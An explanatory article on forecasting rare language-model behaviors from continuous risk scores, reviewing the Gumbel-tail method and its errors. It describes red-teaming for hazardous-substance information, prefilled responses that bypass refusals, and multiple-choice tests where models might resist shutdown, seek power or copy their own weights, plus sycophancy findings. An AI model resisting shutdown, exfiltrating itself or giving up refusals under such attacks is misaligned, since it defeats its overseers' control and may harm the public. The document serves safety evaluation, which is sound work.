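# Continuous Risk Scores as Stand-ins for Rare Yes-or-No Behaviors in Tail Forecasts

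## Why a rare behavior is forecast from a continuous score

A language model is a program that takes a text, the query, and produces another text, the response. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it for undesired behaviors, such as giving instructions for a weapon or writing insecure code. A behavior here is a yes-or-no property of a response. Tail forecasting uses statistical methods to estimate from such a test how a behavior will appear when the model answers far more queries than the test contained. The tail is the upper end of a distribution, here the small share of queries with the highest risk.

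The methods exist because developers test a model on far fewer queries than it receives once deployed. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the AI developer Anthropic's summary of its own research for a general audience, notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples while a deployed model processes billions of queries a day. The evaluation set is the m queries that a developer scores before release, and the deployment set is the much larger number n of queries whose risk the developer wants to forecast. The standard methods assume that both sets come from the same distribution and differ only in size.

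### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a developer puts m queries to a model, takes one response to each and finds the behavior in none of them. If the true rate is r and the responses are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^m. It falls to 5% when r is about −log(0.05)/m, or 3/m (all logarithms are natural). At any higher rate, the behavior would have appeared at least once with more than 95% probability. Doctors have long used the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

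A thousand clean responses therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. For a model that answers a million queries a day, that could mean anything from no failures to 3,000 a day. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem when they trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand responses typically contained no insecure comparison, whether they came from the original model or the retrained one. The upper limit was about 0.15% for both, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. To tell the two rates apart, they needed a few hundred thousand responses in total. Clean results of this size are common in published safety work. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with no failures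 in 2,800 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11% (own calculation).

A forecaster can't extrapolate from a column of zeros, because extrapolation uses the spacing of the highest values to estimate how quickly still higher ones become rare. Ten zeros have no spacing, so the slope of a line through them is undefined. Forecasters therefore replace the yes-or-no outcome with a risk score, a continuous number that they assign to a query or a response and that should rise with the chance of the behavior. Two queries that both received harmless responses can have very different scores.

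### Two sources of chance

Whether the behavior appears in a test depends on the query and on which response the model happens to give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can refuse a query one time and give a harmful answer to the same query the next.

The choice of response can greatly affect how many requests appear to produce harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests and had a judge model mark each response as harmful or harmless. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests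 produced at least one harmful response. Some of this increase may come from the judge, since an average of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would put about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful response in the same group (own calculation). However, the same judge marked harmful responses for only 17.9% of the requests with another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole figure unless the judge's error rate is far higher on Llama's responses.

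Ordinary tests seldom sample enough responses to observe a rare behavior. If an unsafe response has a probability of one in a million, a test that samples ten responses per query will almost certainly miss it, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out.

There are also settings where the response involves no chance. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, follow earlier work by Wu and Hilton and study models that always output the token with the highest logit (the raw number a model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities). They ask how often a random query makes the model output one particular token, with true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Because each query either produces the token or does not, a useful score has to come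 from the logits.

Where the model does sample its responses, the natural score is the elicitation probability p: the probability that one sampled response to a fixed query shows the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built their forecasting method on this quantity. They do not extrapolate p directly, however. They first convert it into the elicitation score

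ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63 on this scale, 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. The reverse formula, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), gives a valid probability for any ψ an extrapolation reaches.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The survival function S gives the fraction of queries whose score exceeds a given value. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. In one of these, the tail of the Gumbel distribution, log S falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this kind of tail. They argue by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss tends to change linearly with the logarithm of the amount of optimization, since taking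 the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimization. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

The fit takes a few lines of arithmetic. In an invented evaluation set of 999 queries, the ten highest elicitation scores are −1.35, −1.52, −1.56, −1.66, −1.69, −1.71, −1.76, −1.78, −1.79 and −1.82. The riskiest query therefore has a probability p of 2.1% of eliciting the behavior, and the tenth riskiest has a p of 0.2%.

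1. Estimate the survival at each score from its rank. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score, which also matches the plotted points of Jones and colleagues. The ten values here are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.010.
2. Regress the logarithm of these values on ψ by ordinary least squares. The result is log S = aψ + b, with a = −4.95 and b = −13.63.
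3. Find the score that one query in n exceeds by setting S to 1/n and solving for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

For n = 100,000 the line gives a score of −0.43, or p = 0.22. For a million queries it gives 0.04, or p = 0.38 (own calculation). The method thus forecasts that a query among the million will elicit the behavior more than a third of the time, although no query in the evaluation set did so more than 2.1% of the time.

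The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b where it should have log n + b. The plus sign follows from the previous line of their derivation, log(1/n) = aQ + b, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form. With the printed sign, the example would yield p = 0.996 for a million queries.

In terms of probability, the straight line is a power law in which −log p for the riskiest query is proportional to n^(−1/a). In the example, each tenfold increase in deployment size multiplies −log p by 0.63.

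With only ten points, the highest one strongly affects the slope. If the riskiest query in the example had an elicitation probability of 3.0% rather than 2.1%, with everything else unchanged, the forecast for a million queries would rise from 0.38 to 0.50 (own calculation). Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points and the ranks converted as above, random variation alone makes the forecast too high on average, even when the true tail is perfectly straight.

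### Four quantities that a forecast may target

A statement such as "the behavior will be rare in deployment" can refer to at least four different numbers. The table defines them and calculates them for two invented models that answer the same three queries.

| Quantity | Definition | Model A: p = 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Model B: p = 0.60, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest p among the n queries | 0.30 | 0.60 |
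| Threshold frequency | Fraction of queries with p above a chosen threshold τ, here 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Occurrence rate | Mean of p, the expected share of responses with the behavior when each query gets one response | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Aggregate risk | Probability of at least one occurrence when each of the n queries gets one response | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Over many rounds of these three queries, the two models would fail equally often, but a developer worried about queries that reliably break the model would find a problem only in model B. Jones and colleagues call the threshold frequency "behavior frequency", a name that is easy to misread because the number can be zero for a model that shows the behavior in a fifth of its responses.

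The tail line gives some of these quantities more directly than others. The worst-query risk for n queries is only roughly the p that corresponds to Q(n), because the true maximum varies from one deployment to the next. Angell and colleagues give the exact relation. If a fraction f of queries has an elicitation probability above τ, at least one of n queries will exceed τ with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. At f = 1/n this is about 63%, so even with a perfect line, the worst query in deployment will more likely than not be worse than the forecast. The threshold frequency comes from reading the line in the other direction. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, and the line predicts that about one query in five million will score higher.

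The occurrence rate and the aggregate risk depend on all queries, including the many with a small p. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the top 1/m of the distribution from the line and the rest from the evaluation set. If the queries are random draws, the average aggregate risk depends only on the occurrence rate r and equals 1 − (1 − r)^n. With a rate of one in a million and a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but approximate this chance as nr, which gives 100%. The approximation is accurate only when nr is well below one.

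The 3/m rule applies to the occurrence rate in a test with one response per query. The worst query in deployment may still have an elicitation probability close to one.

### What a stand-in score has to satisfy

The worked example treated p as known. In practice p is rarely known, so the forecaster fits the line to a substitute. Four properties of that substitute determine whether the result still forecasts the behavior.

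The score has to rank the riskiest queries correctly. Only the top ten enter the fit, so errors in the order of the other 989 matter little as long as none of them belongs in the top ten. If a dangerous query ranks 300th because the score does not reflect what makes it dangerous, the line is fitted to the wrong queries and the forecast can be far too low.

Even if the score ranks queries correctly, the forecaster also has to know the link function, which gives the true probability of the behavior at each score. Suppose the score is the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and that sentence accounts for a tenth of all harmful responses to every query. The ranking is then perfect, but a forecaster who treats the score as the true probability will underestimate the occurrence rate by a factor of ten. The error in the threshold frequency is much larger. A query's true elicitation probability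 exceeds 0.5 once its score exceeds 0.05. The line from the worked example puts about one query in 3,600 above a score of 0.05 but only one in five million above 0.5, so the forecaster underestimates the threshold frequency by a factor of about 1,400 (own calculation). The link also has to hold at the extreme scores that the extrapolation reaches, where the forecaster has the fewest observations to check it against.

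The tail of the score must be regular on the scale used for the fit. The tail index ξ describes a tail's shape and is positive for a heavy tail, zero for one that decays exponentially and negative for one with a hard upper limit (Zhou, 2026, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*). The Gumbel-tail line corresponds to ξ = 0. The index depends on both the score and its scale, so the same classifier outputs can look irregular as probabilities but regular after a logit transform. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is too high when the tail is lighter than exponential and too low when it is heavier.

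A tail can also look straight throughout the evaluation set and change beyond it. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a chat model that will probably do something forbidden when given a rare kind of prompt, which makes up about one in 100 million. A developer who tests a million prompts will most likely miss all of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include roughly a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast is too low, possibly by a wide margin. A better curve would not help if the scores of common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

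Finally, the forecaster must measure the score accurately in the region of the fit. This is hardest where p is tiny. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the forecaster samples 100 responses, the observed share will be zero about 99% of the time. The corresponding ψ is minus infinity, which a regression cannot use. Otherwise, the share will be at least 1%, a hundred times the true probability, and the query may enter the top ten by luck.

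The scores researchers have tried on language models meet these conditions to very different degrees. The log-probability of a target string is the sum of the model's log-probabilities for each token of one fixed text. Computing it takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same content. A keyword probability covers only one revealing word, given the text before it. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the undesired answer option can serve directly as p. Repeated sampling estimates p as the share of sampled responses that show the behavior, and it needs more samples as the behavior becomes rarer. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing responses from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then weighting each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. When the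 behavior is the output of a single token under greedy decoding, the score can be that token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the behavior occurs exactly when this difference is positive. A classifier's output is a separate model's estimate of the probability that a response shows the behavior. Its use for forecasting depends on calibration, which is how closely the estimated probabilities match the observed frequency of the behavior among responses given the same estimate.

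## Probabilities of target strings, keywords and answer options

A single pass through a model gives the log-probability of any fixed text, so researchers can score hundreds of thousands of queries with little compute. Jones and colleagues used these scores in most of their experiments. To check a forecast, they needed scores for both the evaluation set and the deployment set, and sampling many responses to every query would have taken far more compute. They studied whether models give out information about hazardous substances and whether they choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions.

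### Forecasts for nineteen hazardous substances

The first experiments cover ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each one, the researchers wrote a sentence that contains harmful information and picked out a revealing keyword. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful then generated, for each substance, 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information without hinting at it. The researchers removed every query that contained the keyword, because a real attacker would not yet have the answer.

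As a harmless example, suppose the queries ask for the capital of Australia, the target sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the keyword is "Canberra". The string probability is the probability that the model responds with exactly this sentence. For the keyword probability, the researcher prefills the response, putting "The capital of Australia is" at its start, and computes the probability that "Canberra" comes next. If the model opens with those five words in one response out of 1,000 and then names Canberra 90% of the time, the string probability is 0.0009 and the keyword probability is 0.9.

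Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They divided the queries into non-overlapping evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the Gumbel-tail line to the ten riskiest queries in each evaluation set and compared its forecast with the highest score in the deployment set. Their baseline, a log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to the elicitation scores of all evaluation queries and calculates the maximum to expect among n draws from it, so it extrapolates from typical queries.

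The table gives the average errors, including those for the multiple-choice questions described below. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Forecast | Score | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, hazardous substances | String probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Threshold frequency, hazardous substances | Keyword probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
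| Aggregate risk, hazardous substances | String probability | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst-query risk, single multiple-choice questions | Option probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Worst-query risk, sets of ten questions | Combined option probabilities | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Threshold frequency, single multiple-choice questions | Option probability | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the worst-query risk of the hazardous strings, the Gumbel-tail forecast was wrong by a factor of about 47 on average and the baseline by a factor of about 235. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, which is a factor of thousands (own calculation). Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by 0.68 orders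 of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method but only by 0.08 for the baseline. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within one order of magnitude was 86%.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk.

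String probabilities were too small for a useful test of the threshold frequency, so the researchers used keyword probabilities with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per substance and made a forecast whenever fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. The two methods differ most on this test, with forecasts typically off by a factor of 6 for the Gumbel-tail method and about 4,500 for the log-normal method. A moderate error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in how often the tail crosses a fixed level. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude, while the log-normal error only fell from 3.66 to 3.45. Roughly half of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from random variation between evaluation sets, whereas the log-normal forecasts were wrong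 in the same direction almost every time. But a developer with a single evaluation set can't average out this variation.

An error of 0.8 is also less impressive than the comparison with the baseline suggests. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the true frequency had to be below one in 1,000, and with 100,000 queries per substance, the lowest observable frequency above zero was one in 100,000. (A logarithmic error is undefined where the true frequency is zero.) A fixed guess of one in 10,000 would therefore never have missed by more than one order of magnitude (own calculation). The Gumbel-tail method missed by 0.76 orders of magnitude on average in this setting. Such a guess would be unreliable in a real deployment, where the frequency may be far below one in 100,000, but here the range of possible answers was narrow and the log-normal baseline was easy to beat.

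For the aggregate risk, the researchers used string probabilities again and drew queries with replacement so they could simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts rose slowly, from 1.14 orders of magnitude for deployments of 10,000 queries to 1.36 for deployments of 500,000. They also found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high string probability, because many small probabilities add up.

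Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasts on a practical decision. A red-teamer, whose job is to find queries that break a model, has a fixed budget and can generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 10 to 100 times the price per query. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the higher string probability in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This use is less demanding than a safety forecast because it only requires ranking two scores for the same sentence correctly. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

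In all of these tests, the researchers checked forecasts against true values that were also string or keyword probabilities. The errors therefore measure how well the line predicts the score on new queries, not how often the model would give harmful information in any form, which depends on the link between score and behavior. A smaller experiment with sampled responses comes closer to measuring that behavior.

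### Other wordings of the same content

Jones and colleagues point out that two sentences can give the same instructions in a different order, but a string score counts only one of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem before tail forecasting, in *Surface Form Competition*, for multiple-choice tests in which a model picks the answer with the highest probability. Because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, "PC" takes probability away from "computer" even where both would be correct. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all wordings of an answer minus the probability of the one wording that counts. For a forecast, the more useful number is the share of the behavior's probability that comes from the scored string.

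Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this share for memorized texts in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They prompted models with 50 tokens from a text in the models' training data and computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They compared this with the total probability of continuations that differ from the original by at most five token edits, such as a change in spelling or punctuation. For Llama 2 7B and *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text made up 27.5% of this total in the median passage. For OLMo 2 7B and Wikipedia articles, the median was 0.03%.

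These shares are, if anything, too high for the present purpose. The search that Cooper and colleagues used finds only some of the near-verbatim variants, and their total excludes free paraphrases. A model that composes an answer should also spread its probability over more wordings than one that recites it. But the target sentences of Jones and colleagues are much shorter than 50 tokens, which leaves less room for variation.

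The share also differed greatly between passages, which is harder to correct for than a low but constant share. Some passages had an exact-match probability of zero and a near-verbatim probability above 0.8. The zeros arise because the sampling method allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If queries about a hazardous substance behave similarly, a dangerous query can score far below a harmless one because the model is more likely to word the answer differently, and some of the ten highest scores then come from the wrong queries.

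### The ceiling on string probabilities

Even a constant share distorts the forecast. If the target string carries exactly 1% of the behavior's probability p for every query, the string's probability q is 0.01p and can never exceed 0.01. Its elicitation score therefore can't exceed −1.53, but the tail line has no upper limit.

The effect on the fit follows in three steps (own calculation).

1. Assume that the Gumbel-tail line is exactly right for the behavior and has a slope of −3. The fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above p is then S = C(−log p)³, where C is a constant.
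2. Rewrite this for the string. Because −log p = −log q − 4.61, the same fraction is S = C(−log q − 4.61)³. This curve bends downwards and reaches zero at q = 0.01.
3. Find the slope that a forecaster would see. Plotted against the string's own elicitation score, log S has a local slope of −3 × (−log q)/(−log q − 4.61). Near a string probability of one in a million, −log q is 13.82 and the slope is −4.5 instead of −3.

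A line with a slope of −4.5 is too steep for the behavior but not steep enough for the string, whose curve keeps getting steeper as it nears the ceiling. If one query in 1,000 has a string probability above one in a million, the line forecasts that one in 75,000 will have a string probability above 0.005. The true figure is one in 2.3 million, so the forecast is about 31 times too high. The line also forecasts that one query in 140,000 will have a string probability above 0.01, which is impossible. The error in the worst-query risk is smaller. For 90,000 queries, the line gives a string probability of 0.0062, about five times the true value of 0.0013.

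A forecaster who mistakes the string probability for p, as in the previous section's example, makes the opposite error. Because p = 0.5 corresponds to a string probability of only 0.005, looking up 0.5 on the string's line gives a frequency about 300 times too low. The line therefore understates how often the behavior becomes likely, even though it overstates how often the string does.

The table shows the same calculation with the two medians from Cooper and colleagues instead of 1%. In every row, the true slope is −3 and the fit is made near a string probability of one in a million (own calculation).

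| Share carried by the string | Fitted slope | Forecast of how often the string exceeds the value it has at p = 0.5 | Forecast of how often p exceeds 0.5, if q is mistaken for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | −3.3 | 10 times too high | 3.4 times too low |
| 1% | −4.5 | 31 times too high | 300 times too low |
| 0.03% | −7.3 | 21 times too high | 5 million times too low |

The first error stays within a narrow range and at least leads to caution, but the second grows without limit as the share falls. A forecaster who has measured only string probabilities can't tell which row applies.

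A larger evaluation set does not remove the first error. Schwarzer and Niekum list bounded tails among those for which the straight-line assumption fails, and their analysis shows that the resulting error stays comparable to the sampling noise however large the evaluation set is. For a tail like that of a normal distribution, the error gradually becomes small relative to the noise as the set grows.

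In the experiments on hazardous substances, two thirds of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too high, which is consistent with a ceiling on the score. However, about three quarters were also too high for the multiple-choice questions, where the score can approach 1 and has no such ceiling. Part of the excess must have another cause, such as the upward bias that Schwarzer and Niekum found for fits to ten points.

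### The chance of reaching the keyword

Keyword probabilities avoid tiny numbers because they skip the part of the response where a model is most likely to refuse. The probability that a response follows the target sentence up to and including the keyword is a product:

P(opening words and keyword | query) = P(opening words | query) × P(keyword | query, opening words).

The keyword score is the second factor alone. Two queries can both have a keyword probability of 0.9 even if the model would produce the opening words by itself once in 1,000 responses to the first query and once in a billion responses to the second. The queries receive the same score, although the model is a million times more likely to produce the sentence in response to the first.

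Leaving out the probability of the opening words can also change which queries look dangerous. Once those words are in place, the keyword's probability is high mainly when the model has learned the answer and the query points to it. A query that overcomes the model's training to refuse therefore gets no higher keyword score for doing so, even though it may be the one that causes harm in deployment.

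Jones and colleagues note that the keyword measure assumes an adversary who can prefill responses. If a developer offers this feature, the keyword probability describes something an attacker could do, at least for this one sentence. Otherwise, the forecasts concern an event that doesn't occur. The score is then too high for the target sentence, because it leaves out the probability that the model writes the text before the keyword. It may still be too low for the overall chance of revealing the keyword, since the model could do so in many other sentences. A score for the first word of a response has no earlier text to leave out, and Schwarzer and Niekum later used one on real user prompts.

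### From threshold frequency to occurrence rate

The smallest error for the hazardous substances, 0.80, is for the threshold frequency, which can be far lower than the occurrence rate. If the tail line holds, the gap between the two depends only on the line's slope and on τ.

Write the line as S(p) = C(−log p)^α, where α is the slope without its minus sign. The threshold frequency is then C(−log τ)^α. The occurrence rate is the mean of p over all queries. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under its survival function, so

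occurrence rate = ∫₀¹ C(−log p)^α dp = CΓ(1 + α).

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers, so Γ(4) = 6 and Γ(6) = 120. The constant C cancels in the ratio of the occurrence rate to the threshold frequency, which is Γ(1 + α)/(−log τ)^α. At τ = 0.5, this ratio is 18 for α = 3 and 750 for α = 5 (own calculation).

This is because a steep line puts many more queries at moderate probabilities than at high ones. With α = 3, queries above 0.5 account for only about 3% of all occurrences, and with α = 5 for less than 0.1%. In the worked example of the previous section, where α was 4.95, the line puts about one query in five million above 0.5, but implies that the behavior occurs in about one response in 7,500. A developer with a million queries a day would see a query above 0.5 roughly once every five days, but about 130 responses with the behavior each day (own calculation).

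This conversion is valid only if the line holds down to low enough elicitation probabilities. Most of the area comes from probabilities around e^(−α), which is 5% for α = 3 and 0.7% for α = 5. The line must fail somewhere far below that point, because a survival function can't exceed 1, but the queries there add little to the area. If the line already fails near e^(−α), the ratios of 18 and 750 no longer apply. The forecaster then does better to average the measured probabilities of the evaluation set and use the line only for queries with higher probabilities, much as Jones and colleagues do when they simulate the aggregate risk.

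When ordinary users each ask once, the number of failures depends on the occurrence rate. We can't work out that number from a forecast that almost no query exceeds 0.5, even if the forecast is correct.

### Multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions

In the second set of experiments, the query consists of a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular application) followed by a fixed question. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether some harmless system prompt, such as one for a legal or medical assistant, might lead a model to prefer a misaligned action. They tested only the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the system prompts and questions. It wrote about 100,000 system prompts for 21 domains in 15 tones. Of the questions, 41 concerned power-seeking, 33 self-preservation and 33 self-exfiltration (copying its own weights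 or other important information to an outside location).

Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one misaligned. One item asks whether the model would accept or resist a temporary shutdown that an update requires. Jones and colleagues prefilled the start of an answer, up to the bracket before the option letter, and took the probability of the misaligned letter as the elicitation probability. With only two options, 0.5 is a natural threshold because a model that always takes the most probable option chooses the misaligned action when its probability is above 0.5. For such a model, the threshold frequency equals the occurrence rate over system prompts, and the gap calculated above disappears. They did not forecast the aggregate risk here, because a developer can have the model choose its most probable option.

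On single questions, the Gumbel-tail method predicted the highest probability of the misaligned option with an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In the summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues describe this as an error 2.5 times lower. But the average includes many easy cases, in which a system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the probability above 0.5. When no prompt had done so, and a forecast would have been most useful, the absolute errors were 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal method. Underestimates are also more dangerous than overestimates, and the log-normal method underestimated the highest probability in roughly nine out of ten cases, compared with about a quarter for the Gumbel-tail method.

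A single question is a weak measure of a trait such as power-seeking, so the researchers also drew random sets of ten questions about the same trait. They gave each system prompt one combined score: the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum of its ten probabilities. The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was clearest on individual questions and mostly disappeared with these combined scores. Averaged over the three scores, the simpler baseline had a slightly lower absolute error (0.056 against 0.073), although the Gumbel-tail method still had a lower error on the logarithmic scale (0.104 against 0.136). The advantage may have shrunk because combining ten questions evens out extreme reactions to any one of them, which brings the scores closer to the normal distribution that the baseline assumes.

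### Option letters and open-ended conduct

Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it responds to open-ended prompts. Earlier and later work on the multiple-choice format gives some idea of the possible size and direction of the difference.

A model that responds freely may begin with a sentence instead of an option letter, or with the word "A" as an article in a sentence that goes on to choose option C, as *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) explains. The probabilities of the letters as first tokens then have little to do with the answer, a problem that prefilling the answer solves. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token answers with the text that models went on to write and found that the two disagreed in more than 60% of cases in the worst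 settings. The disagreement persisted when the prompt pushed the model to start with an option letter, and was especially strong for models with extensive training on conversations or safety. Some of the disagreement arose because the models refused to answer in the text.

When its answer is prefilled, a model cannot refuse, ask for clarification or propose another option. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied how the multiple-choice format affects refusals, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They rewrote the questions in open-ended form and sampled ten responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of questions it had refused in most of its open-ended responses, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it had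 never refused.

The change was triggered by the instruction to answer in a fixed format rather than by the presence of options. Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama by switching off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically starts a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. The heads that select a letter therefore seem to compete with refusal, although the effect is modest and was weaker in Qwen.

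This evidence applies only partly to the questions about misaligned actions. The safe response to a question about a weapon is to refuse, which the format prevents, whereas a question about a shutdown has one safe option out of two, so a model can behave well without refusing. The evidence applies more directly to the keyword score, which also starts after the point where a model would refuse.

Comparisons on questions without hazardous content suggest that the multiple-choice format often makes models look worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On items that test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views, the models avoided the sycophantic answer in 33.7% of multiple-choice responses and 53.3% of open-ended ones. The gap was 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 3 for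 GPT-5.2, so no single correction would work for all models. Part of the gap may come from differences in scoring, since a judge model scored the open-ended responses and a fixed rule extracted the multiple-choice answers.

*Fake Alignment* (2023) found a difference in the same direction among older models. All of them gave nearly perfect answers to open-ended safety questions, but some did poorly on the multiple-choice versions. Other evidence suggests that the formats agree to some extent. On SafetyBench, a benchmark Gringras cites, models with better multiple-choice answers also tended to write safer text.

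The shutdown question also differs from a test of knowledge because it asks the model to predict its own behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) paired statements from self-report questionnaires with closely matching concrete scenarios. The self-reports often failed to predict even which models would show a trait more strongly than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from the behavior of language models instead of from human psychology and checked the self-reports against 2,500 open-ended samples. Self-reports matched behavior on only one of the five traits, verbosity.

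*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses multiple-choice items to test whether a model prefers power when it has no task to complete, and separate agent tasks to test whether it seeks power as a means to an end. A tail forecast for power-seeking answers applies to power-seeking actions only if the system prompts that make one more likely also make the other more likely. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and the two self-report studies compare different models rather than one model under different system prompts.

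## Elicitation probabilities estimated by repeated sampling

Unlike string and keyword scores, repeated sampling counts every wording of the harmful content and lets the model refuse. However, its estimates of small probabilities are very noisy. The forecaster fits the Gumbel-tail line to the ten highest estimates, which may then mostly reflect luck.

### The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hazardous substances from their other experiments. They counted a response as a success if it contained the substance's keyword, which is only a rough sign of useful instructions. They generated queries with two prompts. The second required every query to contain the question itself, which made it harder to get past the model's refusals. They first sampled ten responses to each of 100 queries and continued only where no query reached an elicitation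 probability of 0.5, since a developer who has already found such a query doesn't need a forecast.

They then sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. If fewer than ten queries produced any successes, they sampled 500 responses per query. The evaluation sets contained 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets 1,000 to 10,000. The forecasts therefore extrapolated by a factor of at most 100, and in some settings not at all.

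The forecast of the worst-query risk was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. Both list the logarithmic error as 0.17, so the main text may have repeated the logarithmic error as the absolute error by mistake. For the threshold frequency, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, or 0.52 after averaging the forecasts from different evaluation sets.

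Jones and colleagues could not run their log-normal baseline here, because it uses the scores of all evaluation queries and many of those queries had no successes. The Gumbel-tail method needs only ten queries with a success. As a substitute baseline, they assumed that the riskiest deployment query would be no worse than the riskiest evaluation query. This baseline had an absolute error of 0.29 and a logarithmic error of 0.47, a factor of about three.

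Developers care most about cases where the highest estimate was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in deployment. In these cases, the Gumbel-tail forecasts had an absolute error of 0.16, compared with 0.57 for the substitute baseline, and 75% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were above 0.5. This percentage is a hit rate that doesn't account for false alarms, so a method that always forecast a value above 0.5 would score 100%.

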